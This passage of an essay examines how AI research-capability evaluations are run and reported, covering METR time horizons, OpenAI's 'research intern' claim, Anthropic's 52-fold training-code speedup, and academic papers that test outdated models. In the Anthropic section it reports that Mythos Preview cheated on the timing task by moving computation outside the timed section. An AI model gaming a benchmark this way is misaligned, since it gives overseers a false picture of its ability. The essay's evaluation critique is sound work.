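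A valid slope also can't show which tasks AI will learn to do. A company's agents could have a horizon of a year and still choose poor experiments, so the company would need people to make those choices. Forecasters who rely on horizons assume either that every essential skill improves along with the average or, like Lifland and Jurkovic, that they can separately estimate how far the slower skills will lag.

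### Whether a fixed test stays fair to newer models

Identical test conditions can be fair to one generation of models and unfair to the next. This is a reason against freezing every condition, although the argument that a fixed setting gives a valid trend seems to favour doing so. GPT-2 is an extreme example. It could not hold enough text to run in METR's scaffold, so METR scored it zero on all but the shortest tasks.

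The best scaffold still varies among newer models. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, which keeps elicitation effort roughly constant and is more useful for a forecast than using one scaffold for every model. Companies also choose a set-up that suits their model.

Token budgets are harder to deal with. A budget that an older model can't use up may cut off a newer one partway through its work, as AISI's cybersecurity results suggest. Raising the budget for newer models avoids this, but then part of the measured growth in time horizons comes from spending more on each task. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, discusses the possibility that such spending has driven much of the recent progress. If it has, growth will slow once companies can't afford to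 raise spending at the same rate. A forecaster can separate the two effects by plotting horizons at both a fixed budget and one suited to each model.

A fixed test may also become easier for reasons unrelated to its conditions. Developers can train models on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively. According to METR, evaluators would have to make tasks more realistic than the ones companies use for training to avoid overestimating real performance, which is difficult. If models keep improving faster on tasks that a program can score than on other tasks, the trend measured on the test will overstate their rate of progress in research.

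METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend beyond that point depends on new tasks. Changing the tasks can change the slope, as it did in January 2026.

### A forecast that allows for test conditions

Forecasters first need test settings that stay constant, or a measurement of the effect of every change. METR measured this effect when it moved its tests to different software, running five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the three models tested with both systems had almost the same horizons with either one. A forecaster can link an old and a new series through the models that appear in both, as statisticians link price indices. This works best if the overlap includes several generations of models, since one model isn't enough to tell whether the change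 affects the slope.

The second is a realistic anchor, a measurement of what current agents can do under the conditions of the research being forecast. The third is a stated conversion between that measurement and the test score. In an invented example, the best model has a test horizon of 12 hours. Inside a company, agents reliably complete projects that would take a staff researcher 2 hours, so the conversion factor is 6. The forecaster treats research as automated when agents can reliably complete 250-hour projects, and expects horizons to double every four months.

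If she compares the 12 hours with the 250, she predicts a wait of about 18 months. But the 250 hours refer to real projects, so she should start from the 2 hours, which gives 28 months. A critic who thinks the factor should be 12 rather than 6 can add four months to the wait without rejecting the whole forecast.

She also has to repeat the realistic measurement, because the conversion factor may change. Suppose that after a year the test horizon has grown eightfold to 96 hours, as she expected, but the horizon on company projects has grown only sixfold to 12 hours. The conversion factor has then risen from 6 to 8, and the horizon on company projects is doubling every 4.6 months. She now expects to wait another 20 months instead of the 16 left in her original forecast, which she would have had no reason to change if she had repeated only the test.

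The ability to complete 250-hour projects is only a proxy for faster AI progress. METR says that converting a time horizon into research speed would require measuring how long people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. That would require detailed computer logs or screen recordings from real work.

A forecaster could avoid this conversion by extrapolating uplift directly. Suppose AI now makes engineers twice as productive, an uplift of 2, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Uplift would reach 20 in about 21 months. If staff overestimate the benefit and the true uplift today is only 1.5, it would take about 26 months. This method needs no adjustment for test conditions because uplift already reflects the tools, budgets and help that people have at work. But it needs better measurements than staff surveys have provided.

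## What may be claimed in public from each setting

A forecaster can look up the test conditions behind a score, but most people see a result as one sentence in a headline or an abstract. That sentence is typically a claim that a system can do something, usually does it, cannot do it, or is changing the pace of research, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | Setting | Evidence |
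|---|---|---|---|
| It can do this | It has succeeded under at least one set of conditions | Generous | One success, checked for cheating and memorised answers, with the number of attempts |
| It usually does this | It succeeds more often than not in a stated use | Realistic | Single-run scores on a fair sample of tasks, with all human help counted |
| It cannot do this | It would fail under any conditions that people could arrange | Generous, with the best current model | Failures with several scaffolds and large budgets, and proof that the same procedure finds the ability in a model known to have it |
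| It is changing the pace of research | Research moves faster than it would without the system | Real use | Progress with and without the system, and good reason to credit AI with the difference |

A few runs can be enough to support a claim that a system "usually" succeeds. A system with a true success rate of 50 per cent would succeed five times out of five only about 3 per cent of the time. The tasks have to be a fair sample of the stated use, since five runs of one task are evidence only about that task.

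A claim that a model "cannot" do something needs far more evidence. A model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, somebody who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested.

Testers can usually write "did not" instead of "cannot" and add the conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an outside test on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. It missed the fifth because of poor research judgement and a tight time limit. The accurate claim is that it did not find the fifth insight in the time allowed.

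### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Read literally, this is a "can" claim, so a few successes would be enough to support it. But the word "intern" also suggests some reliability, since an employer wouldn't keep an intern who failed nine tasks out of ten.

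OpenAI published some evidence on how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers delegate to them. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Given that figure, the agents would have completed fewer than half of the tasks in the group without help even if they had succeeded at all of them. If they succeeded at 70 per cent, they completed fewer than 35 per cent unaided. OpenAI's evidence therefore can't support a claim that its agents usually complete such tasks unaided, though OpenAI did not make that claim.

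The agents' real ability may be higher than this, because a researcher may step in to save time on a run that would have recovered anyway. It may be lower, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Tasks that take several days, which the definition includes, probably need more help, since OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

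Much of the other evidence concerns the amount of use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total.

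Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, and that its evidence is mostly about spending. The objection to self-grading is fair, and OpenAI could answer it by letting an outside reviewer judge a random sample of the delegated tasks. The objection about spending is less fair, because the success and intervention rates are more informative than the spending figures.

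OpenAI was more cautious about the pace of research. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but it noted that its computing power had also grown. It said that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such figures. It also said the figures were consistent with a widespread impression among staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. Staff impressions are weak evidence, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed.

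According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist published a separate post at the same time as the company's account of its AI use. That post discussed the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Many readers will have seen both posts and could easily conclude that OpenAI had measured an acceleration, when it had measured usage, experiments and success on delegated tasks.

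The evidence would support the statement "Our agents complete some research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, usually with human help."

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

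According to Anthropic's system card, the multiple of 52 is an average over runs, not the best run. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos Preview found a way to cheat on the task by moving the computation into a function outside the timed section. It says that it excluded runs that failed validation and that people checked the highest-scoring runs. In a footnote to its public article, Anthropic warned that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be read as a real-world training speedup.

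The average speedup of 52 times is good evidence that Claude can greatly speed up a small training script that has plenty of room for improvement. It is weaker evidence that Claude usually does so, because nine runs at 13 times and one at 403 times would give the same average. The median and the share of runs that beat the human reference would be more useful for that claim.

The human reference is also easy to misuse. The fourfold speedup is what a person achieves in four to eight hours, so dividing 52 by 4 does not show that Claude is 13 times as good as a researcher. Speedups multiply, so a person who kept finding fourfold gains at the same rate would reach 52 after just under three rounds (4^2.85 ≈ 52), or about 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so the actual time is probably longer. Anthropic's description of Claude as "superhuman" at this kind of optimisation is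 reasonable for a working day, but the reference doesn't measure what a person could do in a month.

The task leaves out most of what makes research difficult. Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude did not have to decide what was worth doing. Claude also did not have to improve code that experts had already optimised. Agents in METR's NanoGPT study did have to do this, and their gains were far smaller.

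The system card also shows that changing the scaffold can reverse a comparison between models. One task asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does much of the heavy computation. With the standard scaffold, the best speedup was 399-fold for Mythos Preview and 190-fold for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic reported all three figures, but a company that reported only two could have made either model look better.

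Anthropic did not use the figure of 52 as evidence that research had sped up. Its staff estimated their uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

The company also followed up several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Before announcing a discovery by an AI system, a company should therefore establish who chose the method.

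### Academic papers and understatement

Academics can make the opposite mistake if they test an old model with a poor set-up and draw conclusions about "AI". In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates in OpenAlex, a research catalogue, and kept the 18,574 that reported a numerical result from testing a named language model on a practical task. These papers were mainly about medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

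A language model read the abstracts and, where available, the full text (4,766 papers). Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the strongest model in each paper with that of the best public model at the time of the tests.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median gap to the best public model | 10.45 points |
| Growth of the gap | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw a conclusion about AI in general | 52.5% |
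| Full texts that give the date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Full texts on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Full texts that disclose every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The median gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends on a guess by Gringras and Salahshoor that, where a paper gave no test date, the tests took place 180 days before publication. The gap would be 14.8 points with no delay and 3.8 with a delay of a year. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the gap was only 3.5 points. So the lag is real, but its size is uncertain. Scientific reasoning, probably the field closest to AI research, had the smallest gap, at 3.1 points.

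Small weaknesses in a test can together greatly understate a model's capability. If nine choices each reduce a model's performance by 10 per cent, only 39 per cent of it remains (0.9⁹). As an illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades would reduce Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 81 per cent to 10 per cent. They based only three of the nine steps on results from that benchmark, and each of those also involved a change of model, so the total is very rough.

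The audit doesn't show that any paper reached a wrong conclusion, because nobody repeated the tests with better models. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected authors who reached negative conclusions to have used weaker models than those who reached positive ones, but they found no such pattern. Even so, a gap in every field is reason enough to check academic papers for understatement as routinely as company announcements are checked for exaggeration.

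### A report with both settings

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist. Its core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. They think reporting these would take about two sentences. Testers of research ability should also list the affordances and give a score for each setting.

Testers need to measure a model's score in both settings, because a conversion factor taken from another model may be badly wrong. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on the same safety questions with several scaffolds. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These questions measure behaviour, but *PaperBench* showed that scaffolds can affect ability just as unevenly.

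In this invented report, a company tests a model on 20 tasks from its own past projects. Each task had taken a researcher two days and cost $2,400.

| | Generous setting | Realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per attempt | $200 of tokens, $800 of processor time | $200 of tokens, $130 of processor time |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 1 |
| Selector | Hidden scorer | None |
| Feedback | Exact score after each submission | The project's ordinary tests |
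| Human help | None | One hour of a researcher's time ($150) |
| Cost per task | $16,000 | $480 |
| Average single run | 35% | 30% |
| **Score** | **15 of 20 tasks (75%)** | **6 of 20 tasks (30%)** |
| 95% range | 53 to 89% | 15 to 52% |

The company describes the gap between the generous and realistic results this way: "The model can solve most of these tasks if it gets 16 attempts and a perfect scorer, but it solves fewer than a third of them in the way our teams work today."

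The row for the average single run helps explain the gap, and the tester can calculate it from the existing runs. A single run did only slightly better in the generous setting, so most of the gap comes from the extra attempts and the scorer. The company could narrow the gap by building a better selector, but a bigger processor budget would probably do little.

Based on the report, the company may say that the model "can" solve 15 of the tasks, but not that it "usually" solves tasks across the whole set. It may say that the model did not solve the other five in 16 attempts. The report contains no evidence about the pace of research, but it allows a rough estimate of savings. If the company tries the agent first and gives the failures to a researcher, the average task costs $480 + 0.7 × $2,400 = $2,160, which is 10 per cent less than using a researcher alone.

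If the realistic score is higher because staff have tools or data that the testers lacked, the company should say so and repeat the generous test with those resources.

### If the public hears only the larger number

Readers may remember the 75 per cent and forget the rest of the table. Something similar happened to Anthropic's result. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup*, a summary on a news aggregator, credits the model with "a 52x speedup in training AI models", an interpretation that Anthropic's footnote warns against.

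A company that published only realistic scores to avoid this problem would deprive outsiders of the evidence they need to judge whether a model is dangerous, and would have an excuse to keep its most worrying results private. Low scores can spread too, since a journalist can just as easily turn an abstract about one outdated model into a headline about what AI can't do.

A company can make its results harder to misquote by putting the realistic score first and stating the test conditions in the same sentence as the generous score, instead of in a footnote. For example, it can write "solved 15 of 20 tasks with 16 attempts at each" instead of "75 per cent". A speedup such as 52 times is especially easy to quote out of context, so the company should say what became faster and how slow it was to begin with.

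Some outlets will still print only the larger number. But companies can choose their words very carefully when a misunderstanding could lead to a lawsuit, as Anthropic had reason to do in its share filing. They could take similar care with research claims by showing a draft to 100 people outside the field and asking them whether AI companies can now train their models 52 times as fast. If many say yes, the company should rewrite the draft.
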